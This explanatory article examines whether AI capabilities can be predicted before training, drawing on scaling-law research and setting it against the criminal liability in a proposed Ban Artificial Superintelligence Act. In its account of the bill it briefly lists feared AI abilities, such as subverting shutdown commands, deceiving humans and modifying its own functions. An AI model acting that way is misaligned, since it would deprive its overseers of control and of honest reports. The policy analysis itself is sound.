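# Whether specific AI capabilities can be predicted before a training run, and what that means for criminal liability

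## A crime defined by what an AI system can do

Criminal law usually applies after someone has done harm or tried to. Some recent proposals for governing artificial intelligence would instead make it a crime to build an AI system that can do certain things, whether or not anyone ever uses it to do them. Courts generally punish people according to what they intended, knew or ignored when they acted, but a developer commits to building a system months before anyone can measure its abilities. Whether such a law could work therefore depends partly on how well developers can predict a system's abilities before they train it and how much foresight the law requires of them.

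### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A current example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. When they announced it on 3 September, the full text was not yet public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but a short summary was.

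*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the human mind over a wide range of fields or tasks, and any system that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by bringing down or weakening the US government. Each definition is a capability line, meaning a legal boundary that depends on what a system can do. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, when a competent user prompts and equips it.

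Journalists who covered the introduced bill described a somewhat different test. Joey Cappelletti of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), described a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, or that could plan and execute the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity. Allison Mollenkamp, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), also used "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, described a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. These paraphrases may compress the bill's wording, but all of them omit the word "match" and the phrase about easy modification.

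Both changes would matter to a developer trying to stay within the law. "Match" is a lower threshold than "exceed", so an earlier model will cross it. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term usually reserved for AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the September summary might already have covered a product on sale. The phrase about modification reaches even further, because it would require a developer to foresee what other people could turn the model into with a little more work, as well as what the model can do on the day it is finished.

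The bill also sets capability thresholds lower than either definition. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Mollenkamp's examples are the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes that last ability more mildly, as a warning sign. The sponsors had also described the ban as covering systems with dangerous abilities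 "like subverting shutdown commands" in their 3 September press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

Schlangen's main objection is that existing systems already have these traits. The sponsors themselves wrote in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used within research. The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop exactly such systems. But the objection also bears on foresight, because a developer who trains a larger version of a model that already automates research hardly needs a forecasting method to expect the same ability again. There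 is no comparable precedent for a system that could disempower humanity, so developers would have far less evidence for predicting whether a model would meet that definition.

In their summary, Sanders and Casar list penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for entities. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti reports that the 20-year term would apply "in some cases". The comparison fits the length of the sentence better than the situation of the accused. Someone who assembles a bomb works from a design with a known function, whereas an AI developer chooses a training procedure and finds out much of what the model can do only after training it.

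The summary also extends the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. In US law, an attempt ordinarily requires that the accused intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. If the bill uses the word in that sense, a laboratory that tried to build a superintelligence and failed would still be guilty, and the court would not need to decide whether its model could have become one. If a laboratory built one unintentionally, the prosecutor would have to prove the completed offence rather than an attempt, which again raises the question of whether the laboratory could have foreseen what its model would be able to do.

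A temporary pause on advanced AI would accompany the permanent ban, but its legal boundary is a compute threshold, which depends on the amount of computation used in training and not on what the resulting system can do. According to Stan, the pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

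The sponsors' summary does not specify the mental state the bill requires. Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, but this is an opponent's paraphrase, and the exact wording matters. A clause that punishes recklessness about a system's capabilities is much wider than one that punishes recklessness about, for example, the terms of a charter. Cappelletti's "in some cases" suggests a scale of penalties, but neither that report nor the summary shows where a reckless developer would fall on it. One can say with some confidence only that the bill does not confine its penalties to people who set out to break it.

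Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but the idea of setting legal limits based on what an AI system can do is likely to outlast it. In November Casar called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, "a really important priority" for the next Congress. That bill would also set a limit based on capability. Schlangen points out that the present bill uses the term recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

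### How developers make a model, and what they know at each stage

The work begins with planning. The developer decides how large the model will be, what data to use and how much computation to spend. The amount of computation, or training compute, is a count of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and for the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives it in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, so the proposed pause would not cover it. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, training takes about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, and the pause would apply. The developer can check the estimate against the hardware. For example, ten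 thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations.

At the planning stage, a developer knows whether a training run will exceed a compute threshold, and can shrink the run if necessary. The developer also knows the data, the budget, the abilities of earlier models and the results of smaller trial runs. It can extrapolate from those results using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. The developer has no measurements of the planned model, because it does not exist yet.

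Next comes the main training run, which often lasts weeks or months. The parameters start out as random numbers. The computer feeds the model stretches of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct token would have received a higher probability. The average error in these predictions is the loss, and lower is better. In the standard form, for a text of T tokens,

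L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and the sum runs over all the tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. If it gives it one in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6.

The developer can watch the loss fall during training, but the loss is an average over all the text. Chemistry makes up a small part of most training data, so a model could become much better at chemistry while the loss barely moved. To measure that improvement, the developer has to give the model chemistry problems and record its result, called a task score. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, so those who choose to test them can learn more about the model's capabilities before the run ends.

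After the main training run, the developer carries out post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions so that they become more frequent. Post-training can considerably change what a model does well. The developer may also connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. At this stage the developer has a working model to examine and is forecasting only the effect of the remaining changes.

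Developers test a model throughout its development, though the most thorough tests usually come towards the end. If the model breaks into a test computer, the developer knows that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. The prompt may have been clumsy or a tool missing, and someone else may succeed with the same model next month. *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for lawyers, notes that models may exhibit capabilities their creators did not expect. Such capabilities may still be discovered after release.

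The bill's regulatory provisions follow this sequence fairly closely. Mollenkamp reports that firms would have to submit pre-development plans to the new department and obtain its final approval before public deployment, so officials would review a project before the training run and again once there is a system to test. The criminal ban on developing a forbidden system also applies between those reviews, when the developer has already committed most of the money but only partly knows what it is making.

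### The parts of a crime

Lawyers break an offence down into elements, starting with an act, such as pulling a trigger. Many offences also require a result, such as a death, and many require a circumstance that makes the act criminal, such as the fact that the goods a person bought were stolen. With some exceptions, an offence also requires a culpable mental state, called *mens rea*.

For an offence of building a dangerous AI system, the act is running the training, but the capability is harder to classify. For someone who develops the system, it looks like a result, since training brings it into existence. For someone who possesses or deploys a finished system, it looks more like a circumstance, since the system already has it. The bill as Schlangen describes it covers all of these people, as well as those who fund such a system. A company deploying a model can read the test reports first,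 but an investor who pays for a training run may know less than the engineers, who are themselves relying on a forecast.

American lawyers commonly rank mental states in the order set out in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. A broken window can illustrate most of these states.

- **Purpose.** A man throws a stone at his neighbour's window because he wants to break it.
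- **Knowledge.** He throws the stone at a vase standing behind the closed window. He has no wish to break the glass, but he is practically certain that he will.
- **Recklessness.** He practises golf shots towards the house. It occurs to him that a ball may well go through the window, and he carries on regardless.
- **Negligence.** He plays the same shots and the danger never crosses his mind, though any reasonable person would have noticed it.
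- **Strict liability.** The usual example is a motorist. In many places a driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even if a faulty speedometer showed a lawful speed, because the prosecutor need not prove any guilty mental state.

The definitions vary slightly by element. Knowledge of a circumstance means awareness that it exists, while knowledge of a result means awareness that it is practically certain to follow. Recklessness and negligence both involve a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but only recklessness requires that the accused was aware of it.

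According to *Artificial Guilt*, most ordinary criminal statutes require that the accused knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that the conduct was against the law. Some regulatory offences, for example in export control, require the accused to have acted "willfully", which includes knowing that the act was unlawful. The guide deals mainly with harm that AI systems cause, and it concludes that their unpredictability "arguably shields" developers wherever the law requires knowledge or willfulness. A capability offence removes part of that protection because the prosecutor no longer has to show that the developer foresaw any particular injury. The prosecutor still has to show what the developer foresaw about the system, unless the statute imposes strict liability.

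### Why the moment of the act matters

Criminal liability depends on the accused's mental state "at the time of the act", as Just Security puts it. Punishment is a response to a choice, and people can base a choice only on what is in their minds when they make it. The rule also guards against hindsight. Once a test has shown that a model can help design a pathogen, the outcome tends to look obvious, and a jury could easily assume it was obvious to the engineers a year earlier.

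Suppose a woman leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella, believing it is her own. She has not stolen it, even if she finds a stranger's name on the handle when she gets home. If she then decides to keep it, she is making a new choice, knowing that it is not hers. A developer who discovers a forbidden capability in final testing is in much the same position. The developer did not know about the capability when the run began, and discovering it later does not change that. But keeping or deploying the model after the discovery is a new choice, and the bill has separate prohibitions on possession and deployment.

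A training run lasts for weeks, and the developer could stop it at any point. If a checkpoint tested in the third week shows that the model is close to having the prohibited capability, the developer knows more when deciding to continue than it did when deciding to start. A prosecutor might therefore have a strong case about the end of a run even if the case about its start is weak. This could tempt a developer not to test. The doctrine of willful blindness partly addresses that problem, because it lets prosecutors establish knowledge against someone who deliberately avoided learning the facts.

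People arguing about offences of this kind often conflate whether, and how accurately, anybody can forecast a given capability before the training run with how much foresight the offence requires. The first question is a matter of evidence, and the answer may differ between the loss, the score on a particular test and something as broad as the power to disempower humanity. Legislators settle the second when they choose the mental state the offence requires, such as knowledge or awareness of a substantial risk. Suppose a developer's own forecast gives the planned model a one in five chance of crossing a capability line. The forecast would not prove knowledge, which requires practical certainty, but it might well prove that the developer was aware of a substantial risk.

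## Controlled experiments on training loss

Final loss is the easiest thing for a developer to forecast about a planned model. Loss is easy to measure and falls smoothly as models grow, so it suits scaling laws. Researchers have tested these laws in experiments where they choose every model's size, data and settings.

### How researchers build a scaling law

Researchers start by training a ladder, a series of small models that differ in size and in the amount of text they process but are otherwise built and trained the same way. They measure each model's final loss and fit a formula to the results. Then they put the planned model's size and amount of data into the formula to predict its loss. Most of the uncertainty comes from this last step, because it extrapolates, often to a model that takes hundreds of times more compute than any on the ladder.

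The best-known ladder comes from a team at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the final loss, **N** the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens.
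- **E** is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. Text is never fully predictable, so this floor is above zero.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. A sets the size of this term, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. B and β play the same roles here as A and α do for model size.

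The developer chooses N and D, and the other five values are constants estimated by fitting the formula to measured losses. A computer starts with a guess at the constants, compares the formula's losses with the measured ones, and adjusts the constants until the mismatch stops shrinking. The search can stop before finding the best fit, so researchers repeat it from many starting guesses and keep the best result.

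### A worked example, and a correction

The constants the DeepMind team published were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
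| Corrected constants (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Take the earlier example of a model just under the compute threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The original constants give

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/(10^11)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.2849 = 1.6934 + 0.0755 + 0.0724 ≈ 1.841

and the corrected constants give

L = 1.8172 + 0.0720 + 0.0316 ≈ 1.921

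The same calculation for smaller models shows how the two forecasts drift apart.

| Model | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.84 | 1.92 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, well within the range of sizes originally tested, the two sets of constants predict almost exactly the same loss. For the largest model, their predictions differ by about 4%. The curve is nearly flat there, so if the corrected constants are right, a developer would need more than 2,000 times as much compute to bring the loss down to 1.84.

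The main error was that the DeepMind team's program averaged the mismatch over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made the number so small that the search stopped too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The error also made the results look far too precise. The team reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. Anyone who has to judge what a developer could foresee should therefore treat the developer's stated margin of error with some caution, since competent people can get it badly wrong.

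### Why two laboratories gave opposite advice

The DeepMind team was correcting earlier work from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss follows a power law, so multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same proportion. In their experiments, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided there was enough data. They advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

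Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This follows from their formula because α and β are close. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that when they are close, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The corrected constants also support this choice, because they imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

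The OpenAI curves had fitted the OpenAI runs very well, so the error could not be seen from the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule whatever the length of the run, so losses measured partway through came from models whose learning rate was still high. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises further causes that later researchers added: the laboratories counted parameters differently, raised the learning rate at different speeds at the start of training, and did not adjust other settings to the size of the model. All of these choices affect small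 models most, so they distort the results for small models and change the slope of the whole curve.

### Forecasts of large training runs

The most famous forecast of this kind concerned GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, in which C is the training compute, c is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began but used no results from it, so it could have made the forecast beforehand. It also forecast GPT-4's score on some coding problems, which is a different and harder task.

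Outsiders cannot check much of this because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, compute or data, and it showed the accuracy of the loss forecast in a chart without stating the error as a number.

An open project called Marin has since done something similar in public. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered its forecast in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion training tokens. The final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, which relied on 300 times less compute than the run. The run used 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the amount at which the bill's pause would begin. Still, the two results are good evidence that a developer with a stable recipe can roughly predict the final loss of a much larger run. They are weaker evidence of how often such forecasts fail, because a company has little reason to publish a failed forecast.

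### How far a small ladder reaches

Ladders also cost money, and many researchers believed that models below about 100 million parameters were too erratic to be useful. Lourie and colleagues show that poor tuning causes most of the erratic results. They fitted their law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of 67 million to 134 million, and kept 268 million for the final test. At each size they trained many versions with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training) and used the best one.

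With 4 versions per size, the researchers could see no scaling law. With 16, the points were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a curve appeared but extrapolated poorly. It took 256 versions to predict the larger models' loss accurately. Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Two developers planning identical large runs could therefore have very different grounds for their forecasts, depending on how carefully each had tuned its small models.

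Tuning does not remove the statistical limits. Lourie and colleagues found that the law held across roughly a tenfold increase in scale, but that the small runs gave too little statistical power to extrapolate it precisely. When they fitted the law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart. Most of the disagreement was about E, the floor on loss. None of the small models gets near this floor, so their results provide little information about where it is, yet it makes up nearly all of a very large model's loss.

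They ran into this problem when they compared two ways of arranging a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it within a stable range. The newer arrangement did better at every size where they trusted the curves. If they let each arrangement have its own E, the older one appeared to overtake the newer one at some larger size, but if they assumed a common E, it never did. They preferred the newer arrangement partly because it was easier to tune, which is a sensible engineering reason but doesn't show which would do better at larger sizes.

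Different curves fitted to the same measurements can give different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that fitted four published ladders at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute on each ladder. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But on an artificial data set, two curves both within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

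This conflicts less than it seems to with Marin's success at the same distance. Mlodozeniec and Frei were searching for extremes, and on a nearly flat curve a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Marin's result shows that the team picked a good curve, but not that its data ruled out the bad ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasters calculate the whole range of curves that fit well. A developer who did so would have a range on file before a run, instead of a single number.

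Other tests also suggest that the main problem is how far researchers extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the DeepMind formula describes the 2022 data well when researchers fit it to all of the runs. When they fit it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their own laws contradict each other at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. There, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss that the amount of data would allow. At least one of the laws had to fail by that point, although their measurements showed no sign of it.

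### What the forecasts hold fixed

A loss forecast applies to a particular training recipe. Marin's recipe, for example, sets the model's dimensions and learning rate by rule for any compute budget, so the large run is a scaled-up copy of the small ones. If a developer changes the network's design after finishing the small runs, the fitted constants may no longer apply, and the developer needs at least a few new small runs to find out.

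The data must also stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of their constants depend on how the developer divides text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the model sees fresh text throughout training, so their experiment does not cover a developer who runs short of text and repeats documents. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. Developers have good reason to improve their data between models, and the method handles this change worse than any other.

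These forecasts also cover only the main training run. The Delphi model, for instance, has had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so even a perfect forecast of its loss would leave out whatever post-training would add.

### Why a good loss forecast does not settle a capability question

A legislator may want to ban a skill that barely affects the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from passages that require knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. If a model's loss on those passages falls from 3 to 1, an enormous improvement, its overall loss falls by only 0.00002. An error of 0.2%, as in Marin's excellent forecast, is about 0.004 for a model with a loss of 2, which is 200 times larger than that fall.

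Models improve at different rates on different kinds of text, and an overall average hides these differences. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and measured their loss separately by subject and by regional variety of English. As compute grew, the gap in loss between science and humanities questions narrowed. For written English, the gap with American texts narrowed slightly for Canadian texts but widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan texts.

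A developer worried about chemistry could fit a separate curve to the loss on chemistry texts, which would probably be an improvement. But a model can lower its loss on chemistry papers by learning their vocabulary and the way chemists write up results, without becoming able to plan a synthesis. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might conceal what look like qualitative changes in capability. There is a separate dispute about whether abilities really appear suddenly once the loss passes some threshold.

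Loss is more firmly linked to ability when models are trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier research which found that such models have about the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. If a developer already has a model with a loss of 2.0, its test results are a fair guide to another model that will reach 2.0 on the same data. This is little help to the developer of a model expected to reach a record low loss, because there is no earlier model with that loss to test.

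## Controlled experiments on particular tasks

A ban on a capability concerns what a model can do, so a developer trying to comply would want to forecast task scores as well as loss. Researchers have tried this with the same kind of ladder, testing the small models on questions or coding problems and extrapolating their scores. The results are much more mixed than for loss. Some forecasts have come within a few percentage points of the actual score, but other scores have changed in ways that the smaller models' results did not suggest.

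### Two ways to forecast a score

The more common method goes through the loss. The developer fits a scaling law to the ladder and predicts the planned model's loss. Next, the developer plots each small model's score against its loss, fits a second curve to those points, and reads off the score that goes with the predicted loss. The second curve is often a logistic one, which looks like a stretched S:

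score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score a model would get by guessing, and a is the difference between that score and the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is. Many forecasters replace the overall loss with the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions.

An error at either stage carries into the final forecast, and a steep curve magnifies it. On a hypothetical test with four choices per question, b is 0.25 and a is 0.75. If L₀ is 2.0 and k is −10, a model with a loss of 2.00 scores 62.5%. If the developer predicts a loss of 1.96, 2% too low, the forecast score is about 70%. If the developer also places L₀ at 2.04, the forecast rises to about 77%, more than 14 points too high. The two errors would have cancelled out if they had pushed the forecast in opposite directions,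 but a developer cannot know beforehand whether its errors will do so.

The alternative is to leave out the loss and go directly from compute to the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose this formula for models that all have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

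Q is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that the researchers fit separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model trained with 10^21 operations scores 20% and one trained with 10^22 scores 36%. The values of −ln(Q) are 1.61 and 1.02, so ten times the compute multiplies −ln(Q) by about 0.63. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, a model trained with 10^23 operations will score about 52%, and one trained with 10^24 about 66%.

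When Krajewski and colleagues tried both methods on their own models, the two-stage forecasts were off by an average of 6.4% or 6.7% of the true score, depending on the shape of the second curve, compared with 2.0% for the direct formula. On a set of difficult science questions, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models' scores better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the larger models' scores less accurately. A developer who chose a method by how well it fitted past results could therefore choose the one that forecasts less accurately.

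### The GPT-4 coding forecast

The best-known forecast of a task score used a direct formula of nearly the same form. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and also how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the forecast before GPT-4's training run ended and used only information from before the run began.

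The formula predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed on a given problem. If a small model never solves a problem, the average doesn't exist, because zero has no logarithm. If it succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, measuring the rate takes an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The company published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other five forecasts were almost as good. The main exception was that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

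This is good evidence that a developer can forecast improvement in something smaller models already do occasionally. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that smaller models lack, because the method had to exclude problems that require them. A legislator who wants to ban a new and dangerous ability is mostly interested in abilities that smaller models lack.

OpenAI also described a task on which extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time, ignoring how the bet turned out. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Scores had fallen as models grew, so a developer would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it reversed the trend. The same mistake about a dangerous ability would lead a developer to underestimate the risk.

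### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Anyone can find examples of good and bad forecasts, so it matters how common each kind is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 tasks from an experiment that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. They asked whether each task score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss in a simple way. It did for 18 of the 46, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

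- **Inverse:** scores fell as the models improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improved overall but jumped around too much for a good fit.
- **Trendless:** scores showed no clear relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stayed low and then rose steeply.

The original experimenters had reported a clear trend in the average over many tasks. An average can show such a trend even when results on individual tasks are irregular, because their ups and downs partly offset each other. The average would help a company decide whether a bigger model is worth the money, but a capability line usually concerns one ability.

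Lourie and colleagues also found that a task's trend could change when researchers ran the experiment differently. Of ten tasks that appeared in both the 2024 experiment and a later one, three behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first experiment but rose smoothly in the second. One difference was that the first offered fewer answer choices per question. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the second experiment showed no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in loss to show one. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, scores rose in both experiments, but the trends had very different shapes and noise.

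Researchers comparing loss between models trained on different data have to choose a common text to measure it on, and even that choice affected the results. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when loss was measured on ordinary web pages. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

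Krajewski and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion a few months later. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and tested the models on twelve well-known benchmarks. They fitted the direct formula to the smaller runs and used it to forecast the larger ones. On average, the forecasts were off by about 2 percentage points, or 4.7% of the true score. The table gives some individual results.

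| Benchmark | What it tests | Average miss in points | Miss relative to the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge, no answer choices | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP | Harder programming problems | 1.5 | 13.4% |

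The average error of 4.7% is well above the 2.0% from the comparison with two-stage forecasts. That comparison probably left out the harder, open-ended benchmarks, because 2.0% is close to the average for the six multiple-choice benchmarks alone. Relative errors were larger on the mathematics and programming tests than on science questions. The mathematics and programming tests are also closer to the abilities the Sanders–Casar bill lists, such as automating AI research.

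### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues class an S-shaped rise as irregular because researchers find it hard to extrapolate. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues use can produce an S-shape, so it might fit a curve that Lourie and colleagues would class as irregular. The 39% is the share of tasks that fitted a particular pattern, not the success rate of a set of forecasts, so a lawyer would be wrong to quote it as the chance that a developer's forecast would be right.

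The choice of tasks also matters, because twelve popular benchmarks on which models are known to improve are an easier sample than 46 more varied ones. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points better than guessing, because lower scores were too erratic. This is sensible statistical practice, but the forecast then begins only after the model has started to succeed, and for a breakthrough task the developer would most like to know when that will happen.

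Their models were also all trained on the same mix of text, which included 15% computer code and 10% mathematics. When they trained a second series on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing. The formula still fitted eight other tests well after they estimated new constants. A developer could therefore make a forecast from a series of smaller models trained on the planned data, but a forecast that used constants from earlier models trained on different data could be badly wrong.

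Finally, the forecasts covered only a small increase in compute. The largest runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, compared with at least 1,000 times for GPT-4. They used around 4 × 10^22 operations, about 1/250 of the threshold for the bill's pause. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that they give average errors without working out how wide a range a forecaster should state. Lourie and colleagues describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods might overcome. The two studies suggest that a developer can forecast results on a familiar test fairly well when the recipe is unchanged and the increase in compute is small, but they give little support for forecasts of an unfamiliar ability in a much larger model.

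### Why wrong answers affect a multiple-choice score

Loss and task scores come from the same probabilities, so it is not obvious why task scores should be so much harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the cause of this difficulty for multiple-choice tests, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

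A model usually answers a multiple-choice question by assigning a probability to each choice, and the testing program takes the most probable choice as its answer. Suppose the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the three wrong choices get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6 and the others get nothing. The loss on the correct answer is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92, in both cases because it depends only on that answer's probability. To forecast the score, a developer would also need to forecast how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong choices.

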